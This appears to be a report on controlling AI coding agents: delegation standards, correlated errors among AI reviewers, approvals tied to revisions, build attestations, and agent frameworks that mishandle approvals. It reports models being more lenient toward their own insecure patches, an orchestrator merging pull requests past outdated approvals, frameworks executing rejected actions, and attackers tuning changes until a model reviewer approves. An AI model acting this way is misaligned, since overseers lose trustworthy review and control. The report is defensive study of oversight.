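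OAuth is widely used, and token exchange is a finished standard that organisations can adopt now, but most agent-specific work is at the design stage. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace authority back to the person who started the chain. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on.

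*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on letting an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person granted the necessary permissions. The paper proposes a signed credential that contains the agent's identity and properties, information about the person, and the limits of those permissions. The credential would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons.

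They want the service to store the limits because only the agent can enforce a limit written in its prompt, and it doesn't do so reliably. A user who gives an agent a credit card number and a budget has to trust it to stay within the budget. If a booking site stores the card and the spending limit, it can refuse a purchase that exceeds the limit. Similarly, a deployment service can refuse an agent's request to deploy to production if it has a record that the agent may use only staging.

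Surapani and colleagues focus more on where the decision takes place. Their hierarchy has five layers: the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the orchestrator, its subagents, and the tools that carry out the final action. They want a system to authorise each tool call separately, rather than trust an agent for a whole session because it presented a valid credential at the start. Delegation can branch and merge, so the layers give an order of authority but not necessarily a single path.

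Their review applies its requirements to three configurations that organisations could deploy today, but the full architecture remains a proposal. The two main gaps the review identifies are enforcement while the agent is running and limits on the combined effect of permitted actions. The formula for Aₖ has the second gap too, since it is applied to one action at a time. An agent permitted to make small configuration changes could make a hundred that together produce a large change nobody would have permitted.

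Unlike both, Shajari's proposal lets an agent's authority shrink while every credential remains valid. A person sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and how much it has below that ceiling depends on evidence that the agent is still safe to rely on. A new model, a changed prompt or a failed security control can invalidate that evidence. This suits coding agents, whose models and tools change often, but someone must state in advance which evidence supports which permission. Shajari tested an implementation only in simulated trading and does not claim that the results carry over to other fields.

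Per-action checks are probably the most useful of these ideas for a company that wants to control its own deployments this year. The company runs both the agents and the deployment service, so it needs no outside agreement. South and colleagues' credential becomes more valuable when the agent and the service belong to different organisations, but both must then support the same format.

Several authors are trying to define that format. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for an agent's identity and its delegation chain. Despite the version number, it is one author's proposal. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent delegated actors across several kinds of token and to mark each actor's entity type. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet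 Engineering Task Force, and its April version was set to expire on 1 November 2026.

Another draft submitted to the IETF addresses the earlier actors in the chain. It says that token exchange doesn't define how a delegation path survives several exchanges or how a receiver should validate it. The draft offers six profiles, three in which the chain is declared and three in which it is verified. In each group, one profile discloses the full chain, one discloses part of it, and one discloses only the current actor. A full chain helps an auditor but can also show an outside company how another firm organises its agents.

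The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper for a possible demonstration project. NIST invited comments until 2 April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and how to limit prompt injection. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference abstract *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). This suggests strong demand for guidance, but it is not evidence that any particular design works. The project is intended to produce a practical guide built with commercially available technology, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

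### A valid chain and a bad deployment

Even if these systems worked perfectly, they would establish only that an action was within the limits somebody set. Those limits are a rough translation of what the person wanted. If Ana tells an agent to release the date fix when it is ready, a system can turn that into permission to deploy one revision to production after the tests pass, but it can't easily express what she meant by "ready". South and colleagues propose converting plain-language permissions into rules that a machine can enforce and a person can audit, which would at least let Ana check the translation before the agent starts.

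Shajari points out that organisations have never relied on permissions alone. An employee who is permitted to take an action may still hold back because it seems wrong in the circumstances or because he would have to answer for it. This is partly why companies can give staff fairly broad permissions, and they can't assume the same restraint from an agent with the same permissions.

In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, the conclusion that A says something means only that the system may proceed as though A had said it. A may never have seen the statement. A deployment service can therefore correctly conclude that Ana asked for a release she knew nothing about. If the code in that release still has the day and month reversed, customers will receive the wrong dates even if every grant in the chain is valid.

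## Does a review by another AI agent count as a second check?

A second reviewer should catch the reversed date before customers see it. If that reviewer is another AI agent, its review adds protection only to the extent that it catches defects the first reviewer misses, so approval from an agent that overlooks the same defects adds none.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a defect with probability m, and their misses have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same defects. The probability that both miss a defect is

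m² + r·m(1 − m)

The first term is the chance that two independent reviewers would both miss it. The second is the extra chance that comes from their tendency to miss the same things. If each reviewer misses one defect in five, m² is 0.04 and m(1 − m) is 0.16, which gives these results:

| Correlation r | Both reviewers miss the defect | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
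|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

With r at 0.5, the second reviewer still cuts the share of defects that get through from 20% to 12%. But a team that assumed the reviewers' errors were independent would expect 4%, so three times as many defects would reach its users as it expected.

If the reviewers miss defects at different rates, m₁ and m₂, the formula becomes m₁m₂ + r·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)). If the first reviewer again misses 20% of defects, a second reviewer that misses 50% independently of the first leaves 10% undetected. A second reviewer that misses only 20%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, leaves 12%. A reviewer's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much it adds to an earlier review.

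The formula works better for accidental bugs than for deliberate attacks. An attacker can test a malicious change on a widely available model and rewrite it until the model approves. Another copy of that model will then probably approve it too, however weakly the copies' errors are correlated on ordinary bugs.

### When a model judges its own work

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and linked this ability to a preference for that text. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested for a narrower effect, whether a model is more lenient towards an action when the action appears to be its own. They kept the action the same and changed only how the conversation presented it.

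They tested ten models. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software issues and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. A model gave its rating either in the conversation where it had written the patch or in a new one where the user presented the patch. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked.

When the model rated patches in a new conversation, it scored a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response, mainly because it gave failing patches higher ratings. In another experiment, the researchers planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it judged its own work in the original conversation.

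The model was lenient because it saw the patch in its own earlier output. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, and neither did letting it reason at greater length. A team can therefore largely avoid the leniency by starting a new session for the review. The tasks were short, so the effect may differ in a session that has run for hours.

Clinton describes a security plugin that has Claude review code in the same session in which it wrote the code. This is an easy way to fix faults early, but Khullar and colleagues found the most leniency in this arrangement, so it shouldn't count as a second check. At Anthropic, separate agents review the change again once it becomes a pull request.

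A model that reviews its own work in a new session may still miss the same errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6 (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude then reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a new session. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were right. Reviews in a new session scored 28.6% and those in the original conversation scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two kinds of review also found mostly the same errors.

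This doesn't necessarily contradict Khullar and colleagues. Song used separate sessions to plant the errors, so the model had no earlier decision to defend in the original conversation. Song also asked for a list of faults, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict. In a new session, a model probably gives a more honest verdict but doesn't notice more faults.

### How often different models make the same mistake

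A reviewing agent that uses a different model may still make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

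Two better models can therefore catch fewer defects together than two worse ones if their misses are more correlated. Two reviewers that each miss 20% of defects independently let 4% through. Two that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, let 5.5% through.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses, on pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. With m at 0.08 and r at 0.56, the formula gives nearly the same ratio, with both judges wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

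Among the six leading models in the study, pairs from different companies were about as correlated as pairs from the same company. The leading models were much less correlated with smaller open-weight models (0.07), but those models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A panel of all eleven models contained more independent information than the three leading models, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate (91.5% against 93.3%), so it would be a mistake to choose reviewers only for their independence.

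A larger panel of models doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators did better, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes depending on the dataset. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models on forecasting tasks and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

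All of these tasks ask for a short answer to a set question. A code reviewer has to search for faults that could be anywhere in the code, so two reviewers may miss different faults simply because they look in different places. Their misses could therefore be less correlated than the errors of a panel of judges.

Song's experiment is the closest test of this. A Claude review in a new session and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). In the mixed pair, the Claude review found 56 errors and the GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both missed 65, whereas independent reviewers with the same success rates would both have missed about 54. Under the formula for unequal reviewers, these counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the two reviewers' misses.

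The gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from Claude, because two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. A weaker model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored below Claude's review of its own work. On the code samples alone, a new Claude session scored highest, while the other companies' models did better on the tutorials. Song is the only author, nobody checked the automatic scoring by hand, and the raw output of the Claude reviews is missing. The study is reasonable evidence that a second model can find additional errors, but it doesn't show that switching models reliably beats a second review by the strongest model.

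Shared mistakes are also an old problem in software. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program independently and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), with 48 programs written by coding agents using various models and three programming languages. Out of a million test inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometry error, drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

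Even so, when Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Correlated checks can be well worth running, as long as nobody counts them as independent.

### What Anthropic's review agents find

The most prominent evidence in favour of agent review comes from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026). It describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in a pull request in parallel, check the suspected bugs to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The system comments on changes but doesn't approve them.

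After Anthropic introduced code review by AI agents, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The agents found something in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it alone.

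The system evidently finds real defects that people overlook, but the headline numbers are less informative about how many it misses. The 54% is the share of pull requests that received comments, whether about serious faults or small ones. The 1% excludes bad findings that engineers ignored without marking them. Neither number gives an estimate of m. To estimate it, Anthropic would have to report how many known defects the agents failed to find.

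Clinton's other figure comes closer to the last column of the table, the share of earlier misses that a new reviewer catches. He says Anthropic's automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, and those bugs had already got past whatever checks were in place. If the old and new reviews each missed 20% of all defects, a catch rate of one-third would imply a correlation of about 0.58 between their misses.

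That correlation is only an illustration, because bugs that cause incidents are probably harder to spot than ordinary ones. The test could also have been too easy. Clinton says the review agents can look up information about past incidents, but doesn't say whether Anthropic removed the relevant entries before running the test. If the estimate is right, catching a third of those bugs is a substantial benefit from a check that can run on every change, but the other two-thirds would have got through again.

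Anthropic gives each review agent a narrow focus, and Clinton claims that such agents "do not share biases and blindspots". A narrow focus could well help, because an agent that looks only for access-control faults won't use up its attention on date formats. But if the agents run on the same model, they have the same gaps in what they know.

The correlation studies give little reason to think that different instructions remove those gaps. Hossain and colleagues tested open-weight models with two prompt styles, one asking for a direct choice and the other for scores first. Judges given the same style were no more correlated than judges given different styles. Kohli's count of about two effective votes also held across three versions of the prompt. Neither study gave judges different jobs, as Anthropic does, so neither shows whether doing so would remove the gaps. Narrowly focused agents probably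 overlook less through inattention, but they may all miss a fault that their shared model can't recognize.

Independent studies of AI code review on public projects have tended to measure how developers react. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) covers responses to 54,713 review comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counts a suggestion as adopted if a later commit in the same pull request changes the line it refers to. Agents made 88,011 code suggestions and people made 25,673. The final analysis of adopted suggestions covers 5,518 from agents and 3,467 from people. Agents therefore made more than three times as many suggestions as people, but only 1.6 times as many of the adopted suggestions in that analysis. This suggests that developers find a smaller share of the agents' suggestions useful, although the analysis may leave out some adopted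 suggestions.

Developers' reactions can't reveal defects that no reviewer mentioned. Planted errors can, and in Song's experiment even the mixed pair missed 43% of them.

### Checking against something outside the change

One of the engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that review "mattered when I tested the reviewed changes against something outside the diff" (the display of old and new code). The engineer said review added little when they read only the diff, "like a model would". The other engineer gave a similar account and described a test that had passed in the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine.

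Giving the reviewer information that the first agent lacked is a promising way to reduce correlated errors because it doesn't require a different model. Two sessions that read only a date-format fix both have to guess which format the customer uses. If one also has a spreadsheet that the customer has confirmed is correct, it can find an error in the fix even though both sessions run on the same model.

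Extra information helps a reviewer only if it bears on the possible mistake. In Song's experiment, reviewers that saw the original request as well as the text did no better than those that saw only the text. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for checking code against a specification that people have written. It cites an industrial study in which this made developers 90.9% more likely to adopt the AI reviewer's suggestions than those of an ordinary AI reviewer. That shows the suggestions were more acceptable to developers, but it doesn't show that the reviewer missed fewer defects. A specification can also mislead everyone who uses it. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, an ambiguous rule about angles led some programs to disagree with the reference program in borderline cases.

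#### Tests and proofs

Running the code lets a reviewer see what it does instead of predicting it. But a test is only as independent as the source of its expected answer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites research in which test suites written by language models reproduced the error patterns of the model that generated the code.

A well-chosen input can avoid this. A test with 3 April may pass even if the day and month are reversed, because 4 March is also a valid date. If 13 April is reversed, any program that checks for valid dates will reject it, because there is no thirteenth month. The test then doesn't depend on anyone's belief about the customer's format. Anthropic does something similar when it tests rules that must always hold, such as that one user can never read another user's data.

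Formal proof goes further than testing because it confirms that a program satisfies a precise statement for every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. The proof checker applies fixed logical rules, so it doesn't have a language model's blind spots. Given a precise definition of the smallest enclosing circle, it would have rejected the programs that drew the wrong one. But it would accept reversed dates if the statement also reversed the day and month, so someone still has to review the statement. Writing the statement and the proof takes work, which makes this method easier to justify for a short rule about access to data than for a whole web application.

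#### A person who checks the agent's findings

Results for human annotators and forecasters suggest that a person's errors would overlap less with a model's errors than a second model's errors would. Neither comparison involved code review, and the benefit depends on the person examining the change itself.

Suppose an agent misses 20% of defects and sends Ana a list of what it found. She checks each item carefully and rejects the false alarms, but doesn't look at the rest of the code. This makes the list more accurate, but however good a reviewer Ana is, the two of them still miss 20% of the defects, as if their misses had a correlation of 1.

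The Bashi AI engineer who relied on review agents worked partly this way, though the engineer also checked their findings against real data. As Manji points out, a person who validates an agent's findings may also miss whatever the agent missed. To add an independent check, Ana could read the change before she opens the agent's report, or try a few cases of her own. Even a brief check can find problems that a thorough review of the agent's list cannot, because the list leaves out whatever the agent missed.

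#### Measuring the overlap

A team can measure how independent two reviewers are by planting known defects in a set of changes, having each reviewer work alone, and counting how many defects each one misses and how many they both miss. Anthropic already does part of this. Clinton says his team tries to get malicious changes past new AI reviewers, and that a person has to approve the reviewers' comments until the reviewers have earned trust.

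A test of AI reviewers has to match how the team uses them. Khullar and colleagues found that a model could look reliable when judging another model's code but be too lenient about its own. If agents normally review code in the same session in which they wrote it, a test that uses only code written elsewhere will make them look more reliable than they are.

A test with 100 planted defects can give a rough answer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of the defects, both would miss about 4 of the same ones if their misses were independent, and about 12 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

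## What has to be checked again at each stage on the way to production?

Even a careful, independent review covers only the version the reviewer saw. Suppose Ana reads the date fix at 10:00 and approves it. At 10:20 the agent adds a commit to satisfy a formatting check. At 11:00 a colleague merges another change to the export code, and at 15:00 a server builds the program with a new version of a spreadsheet library. The pull request still shows Ana's approval, but customers run code she never read, in a combination nobody has tested.

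An approval should therefore count for one revision at one time. Git, the system most teams use to store code, identifies each commit by a hash, a short code computed from the commit's contents and history, so changing a single character changes the hash. If the platform stores the hash with the approval, a program can check whether the version about to merge is the one Ana approved. But other people's changes, or changes to the live system's settings or the data it processes, can make an approval out of date without changing the hash.

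| Stage | What may have changed | What to check again | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an edit | The code | Tests, and the review if the diff has changed | Automated tests and a reviewer who didn't make the edit |
| Before the merge | Late commits, withdrawn approvals | That the approval and the test result both belong to the final revision | The code platform |
| On the merged result | The main version | Tests on the combined code | A merge queue, or tests that run after the merge |
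| At build | Libraries, compiler, build machine | That the program comes from the approved revision and a trusted build system | The deployment service, using the build system's signature |
| At deployment | Permissions, settings, the decision itself | That the approval still stands and its conditions still hold | The deployment service |
| During gradual rollout | Real users and data | Errors and wrong results | Monitoring software, with a person or agent who can reverse the release |

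### When an edit cancels an approval

GitHub can dismiss approvals automatically when new commits arrive on a pull request into a protected branch, whose rules every merge must satisfy. Bashi AI used this setting. Manji counts 106 dismissed approvals after the review rule began, on 84 of 332 pull requests. In 51 cases, someone had rewritten the branch so that it no longer contained the approved commit. In 29, a commit had brought the branch up to date with the main version, and in the other 26, someone had added new commits on top of the approved one. Reviewers approved 83 of the 84 pull requests again before they merged.

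These renewed approvals may not involve much new reviewing. One of the engineers said it took "close to zero effort" to approve again after an update that left the diff unchanged. That is reasonable if the diff is unchanged, but a reviewer who clicks through many such requests may also approve one that contains a new edit. A simple program can compare the old and new diffs and request a new review only if they differ. The tests have to run again either way, because the same edit can behave differently on top of a newer main version.

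Another gap is that an approver who makes the last edit may be the only one who has checked it. GitHub has an option that requires approval from someone other than the person who pushed the latest commit. At Bashi AI, the lead's account was the only approver of 71 pull requests, and it had also pushed the last update on some of them. Those pushes only brought the branches up to date, and Manji had not tested whether the option would have rejected the approvals.

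With agents, edits after review become more common. Osmani, Lunt and Wang of the Claude Code team, quoted in Willison (2026), say review now runs continuously, "more like spellcheck while you write". Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before anyone asks a person to look. This finds routine mistakes early, but every fix creates a new revision, so a clean result on an earlier revision is weak evidence about the final one.

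### Testing the gate from its records

Manji wrote a short algorithm that uses GitHub's records to check whether a merge met the two main conditions of Bashi AI's gate. The approval from another account and the passing check must both have come before the merge and apply to the exact revision merged. In simplified form:

```
h        = final revision of the pull request
approved = an account other than the author's approved h before the merge,
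           and that approval was still its latest valid review
run      = latest run of the required check on h that started before the merge
checked  = run exists, passed, and finished before the merge
result   = approved AND checked
```

GitHub already enforces similar conditions on protected branches. The algorithm doesn't rely on that enforcement, so it can find merges made while someone had switched the rules off, merges into unprotected branches, and merges where a tool misread a test result. Manji needed only about a thousand read-only requests to check all 786 pull requests, so a team could run the algorithm regularly.

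The results, again excluding the update bot, were:

| Period | Merges | Valid approval of the final revision | Passing check on the final revision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| First days of the rule, to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Strict enforcement, from 3 October | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |

Before the rule, the tests had almost always passed, and when evidence was missing, it was usually the approval. For 22 merges, a colleague had approved only an earlier revision of the change. In the first days of the rule, 17 of the 18 failures were merges into protected branches made while enforcement was off. Reviewers approved 13 of those afterwards and never approved the other four.

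The six failures under strict enforcement all happened on 14 October. Agents had built a redesign of the user interface as a stack of eight pull requests, each based on the branch of the one below. An engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. Less than two minutes later, the orchestrator session ran one command that merged the upper seven, one after another, each into the branch below it, in 58 seconds.

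Each merge added a commit to the pull request below it. When the command reached that pull request, its approval was for an earlier revision, and the required check had not run on the latest one. This happened to six of the seven pull requests. The checks started 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, and all of them passed.

GitHub allowed these merges because Bashi AI protected only its main and production branches. The gate worked when the combined change, 1,325 changed lines across 56 files, reached the main branch through the bottom pull request. GitHub dismissed the old approval, the engineer approved the new revision, and the check passed before the merge. Combining a stack and then checking the result once is a sensible design. But the records can't show whether the engineer examined the whole change as closely as eight separate approvals would suggest, and anyone who only counts approvals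 would still take the six outdated ones as valid.

A tool can record tests as passing when they failed or never ran, as happened with four earlier merges. On 1 October, enforcement was off, so the team's merge script was the only remaining safeguard. After a failed job ran again, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the required check on the latest commit. It therefore treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests, which the team's change log recorded as passing. The test had failed on three of them, and no run had started on the fourth. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the four changes may have been sound. The script now reads the named check on the exact revision.

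A merge that meets both conditions can still go against what the reviewer decided. GitHub's gate counted the two approvals given "with one precondition" as full approvals. Manji's algorithm would do the same, because it checks the approval status and not the text beside it. Manji recommends that reviewers put a precondition in a request for changes, which doesn't count as an approval.

A passing check can also mean different things on different days. On 7 October, Bashi AI split its required check, called "test", into several jobs followed by a final job that kept the name. The next day it added a test of which database rows each user can access, but that test runs only after the merge. Someone who reads "test passed" a year later needs to know what the check included at the time.

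### Testing the combined code

Suppose the date fix makes a function return text instead of a date, while another agent adds a report that needs a date from the same function. Each change passes its tests on the old main version. Git merges them without a conflict because they edit different lines, and then the report breaks. Bernstein's *Merge queue runbook*, from a small software project, gives this kind of clash as the reason to test the combined changes before merging.

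A merge queue does this automatically. It takes approved pull requests in order, combines each with the latest version of the main branch and the changes ahead of it, and runs the tests on the result. If they pass, it merges the change. Atlassian's *Merge queues open beta* describes a queue for Bitbucket that tests each pull request against the latest state of the branch. The queue repeats only the tests, and nobody reviews the combined code unless the team asks for it.

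Testing one change at a time keeps changes in exact order, but a slow or broken change delays everyone behind it. VirtusLab's *H.7.5 Merge Queue* notes that testing in batches makes better use of each run but makes it harder to tell which change caused a failure. A queue also can't fix an unreliable test. In designing a queue for its own engineers, GitHub (2024) favoured the total number of changes that got through over fairness to any single pull request.

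The number of merges limits what a queue can do. If the tests take ten minutes, a queue that tests one change at a time can merge 144 a day. To merge 30,000 with the same number of test runs, each batch would need about 208 changes. Suppose one change in a hundred breaks a test, independently of the others. The chance that a whole batch passes is

0.99²⁰⁸ ≈ 0.12

A queue that requires every change in the batch to pass would reject almost nine in ten batches. Testing many combinations of changes in parallel helps but needs more machines.

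Companies with far fewer merges also face some of this pressure. GitLab says its customers pushed code 50% more often over the past year but created only 40% more automated test and deployment pipelines. The average push therefore triggered slightly fewer pipelines, although these totals don't show which changes received less testing.

### Moving the tests after the merge

Anthropic has moved away from testing every combination of changes before merging. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the company replaced Git with Scion, an in-house system, for its main repository, and calls the demand for merging code "practically infinite". A Japanese trade report, @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側*, summarises Anthropic's reasoning that a merge queue that locks the whole repository doesn't work when thousands of changes merge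 in parallel. Anthropic therefore concentrates its automated testing between merge and deployment, and Claude fixes the resulting conflicts.

A test result from before the merge is evidence about a single change, while one from after the merge covers everything merged since the last tested version. At 30,000 merges a day, about 208 changes arrive during a ten-minute test. If one of them makes the test fail, finding it by repeatedly halving the batch takes about eight more runs.

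The later test can, however, run on exactly the version that customers will receive. Moving the tests later therefore gives weaker evidence about individual changes but can give stronger evidence about the release, as long as nothing reaches production without passing them.

Manji's algorithm would report a failure for any merge whose required test ran only afterwards, even if the company had followed its own policy. He concludes that when teams move testing to a different point, they have to collect the evidence there. A suitable rule for deployment would be that all required tests passed on the exact revision being released, and that every change since the last release had a valid approval. Without the approval condition, a release could pass its tests while containing hundreds of changes that nobody had approved.

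The main branch may contain untested code for a while, which is safe only if nobody relies on it before deployment. Passages quoted in Second Thoughts' *Anthropic's Scion* show that research jobs at Anthropic also take code from the repository. A gate at deployment doesn't protect jobs that run code straight from the main branch, so they need a tested version or their own check. Each of Claude's repairs is also a new change, so the approval of the original change doesn't cover it.

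People still review every change to Scion itself. According to Second Thoughts, Scion's engineers examine the intent of a change but no longer read every line, and they often had to stop Claude from violating basic constraints of the system. Their approval is therefore evidence that the change is a good idea, but most of the evidence that the code works as intended comes from tests. If those tests run after the approval, the approval alone is a poor reason to deploy.

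### From approved source to a signed build

The approved revision is source code, but users run a program built from it. The build may download a different version of a library, and anyone who controls the build machine can add something that isn't in the source. An attestation is a signed statement that a named party performed a named step on a named revision or file.

In-toto, a framework that Torres-Arias and colleagues presented in 2019, connects such statements into a chain. The project owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may perform each, and which files pass from one to the next. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the hashes of its input and output files. If someone replaces a file between testing and packaging, its hash in the packaging record won't match its hash in the test record.

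Suppose the date fix is now in the main branch as revision 4f2a, and the company's build platform turns it into an image, a package that a server can run. The platform then signs a statement whose main contents are:

```
file:      export-service image, hash 9c71...
built by:  company build platform
from:      main branch, revision 4f2a...
```

Before starting the image, the deployment service computes the image's hash and compares it with the one in the statement. It verifies that the signature belongs to the build platform and that the source is the main branch. Finally, it checks whether revision 4f2a has the required approval and test results.

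If an agent builds an image on its own machine and tries to deploy it, the service refuses because the image lacks the platform's signature. The agent might instead ask the official platform to build a branch that nobody has approved. That image would have a genuine signature, so the service also has to check the branch and revision.

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation that grades how far users can trust such statements. Its levels for builds are:

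| Build level | Main requirement | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build was made | Helps to find mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Makes later tampering detectable |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds and keeps its signing keys away from them | Makes it hard for a build to forge its own record |

Level 3 matters most when agents write the build scripts, because at a lower level a script that an agent controls might be able to influence the statement about its own build.

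SLSA grades source code separately, with levels that rise from version control, through preserved history and enforced technical rules, to review by two parties. Manji cites the working draft's requirement that two trusted persons agree to a change on a protected branch. Read plainly, this means an agent's approval doesn't count as one of the two, however good a reviewer the agent is. But a tool that tests the requirement by comparing accounts would have accepted all 71 changes at Bashi AI that relied on an approval submitted by a session.

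A signature can't show that a review was any good. If the platform signs a statement that Ana approved revision 4f2a, nobody can alter the statement without detection, but the signature doesn't show that she read the code or that an agent wasn't using her account. An image that swaps the day and month in dates can have a valid signature for every step, because each party did perform its step on the faulty code.

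### When software loses the decision

The deployment service also has to carry out the decision it receives. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (November 2026), Deng, Lu and colleagues tested two requirements, that a rejected action never happens and that an approved action finishes if it is still possible and permitted. They needed the second because an agent that does nothing would meet the first. They judged the outcome by the state of a simulated shop, bank or other service rather than by the agent's own report.

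Three language models each faced 100 situations in the shop, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They carried out none of the 300 rejected actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In one of the seven unfinished cases, a model cancelled one order but asked again about a second cancellation that the user had already approved. In another, the model stopped to disclose a price difference, which may have been right.

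The software around the models lost more decisions. CrewAI, a framework for running agents, didn't carry out 336 of 672 approved actions because, after certain pauses, it saved the approval but didn't reschedule the approved step. When the researchers repaired a copy of the code, all 672 finished. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when two approvals arrived in one reply, only one of the two cancellations went ahead, in all three tasks and with every model. Both went ahead when the approvals arrived separately.

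Similar losses would matter in a deployment. If an engineer approves updates to two services that depend on each other, but only one update is deployed, the live system is left in a state that nobody approved.

Of 59 public workflows that the researchers could compare for n8n, a tool that connects web services and automates tasks, four carried out an action after it was rejected. Three waited for an answer but never checked it, so they sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a post regardless. The fourth followed its rejection path, but that path recorded the status as "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so an inspection that looked only for that step would have passed them.

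The closest parallel to a waiting deployment comes from tests of Agno, another agent framework. In four tests, a person approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then went through, which meant the transfer would break that condition, but Agno carried it out every time. In four other tests, the person withdrew one transfer and approved a different one, and Agno executed the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new message. A deployment service could avoid both faults by checking the latest decision and its conditions just before it acts.

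Deng and colleagues found that specific versions of widely available tools can record a decision correctly and then fail to follow it. They chose situations likely to expose problems, and the 672 CrewAI runs repeat variations of 42 proposed actions, so the figures don't estimate how often approvals fail in ordinary use. None of the tests involved releasing software. A team can look for the same faults by running its deployment process twice in a test environment, once with an approval and once with a rejection, and checking what actually changed.

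### Checking again as users arrive

Many teams release a new version to a small share of users first and expand the release only if nothing goes wrong. This tests the approved code on real data for the first time. An agent can watch the release if it has narrow permissions and a clear rule for when to stop.

In an example from Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, an agent releases one identified revision of a claims website to staging and checks its status. It reverses the release if more than 1% of requests to any part of the site cause a server error. The agent has a deployment token only for staging and can use only the tools for releasing, checking and reversing.

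The same pattern could work for a gradual rollout in production, but an error limit wouldn't catch the reversed dates. The export button would still produce a spreadsheet, so the server would report success. A better check would export the same records with the old and new versions and compare the dates. Those records would need to include dates whose day and month numbers differ, because 5 May looks the same in either order.

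When the check finds a problem, returning to the previous version is usually safer than deploying a new fix, because the previous version has already run in production. But its old test results may no longer apply. If the release also changed the database's structure, the previous version may not work with the new structure, so the team should test switching back before the release begins.

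## Which permissions should an agent that ships its own work not have?

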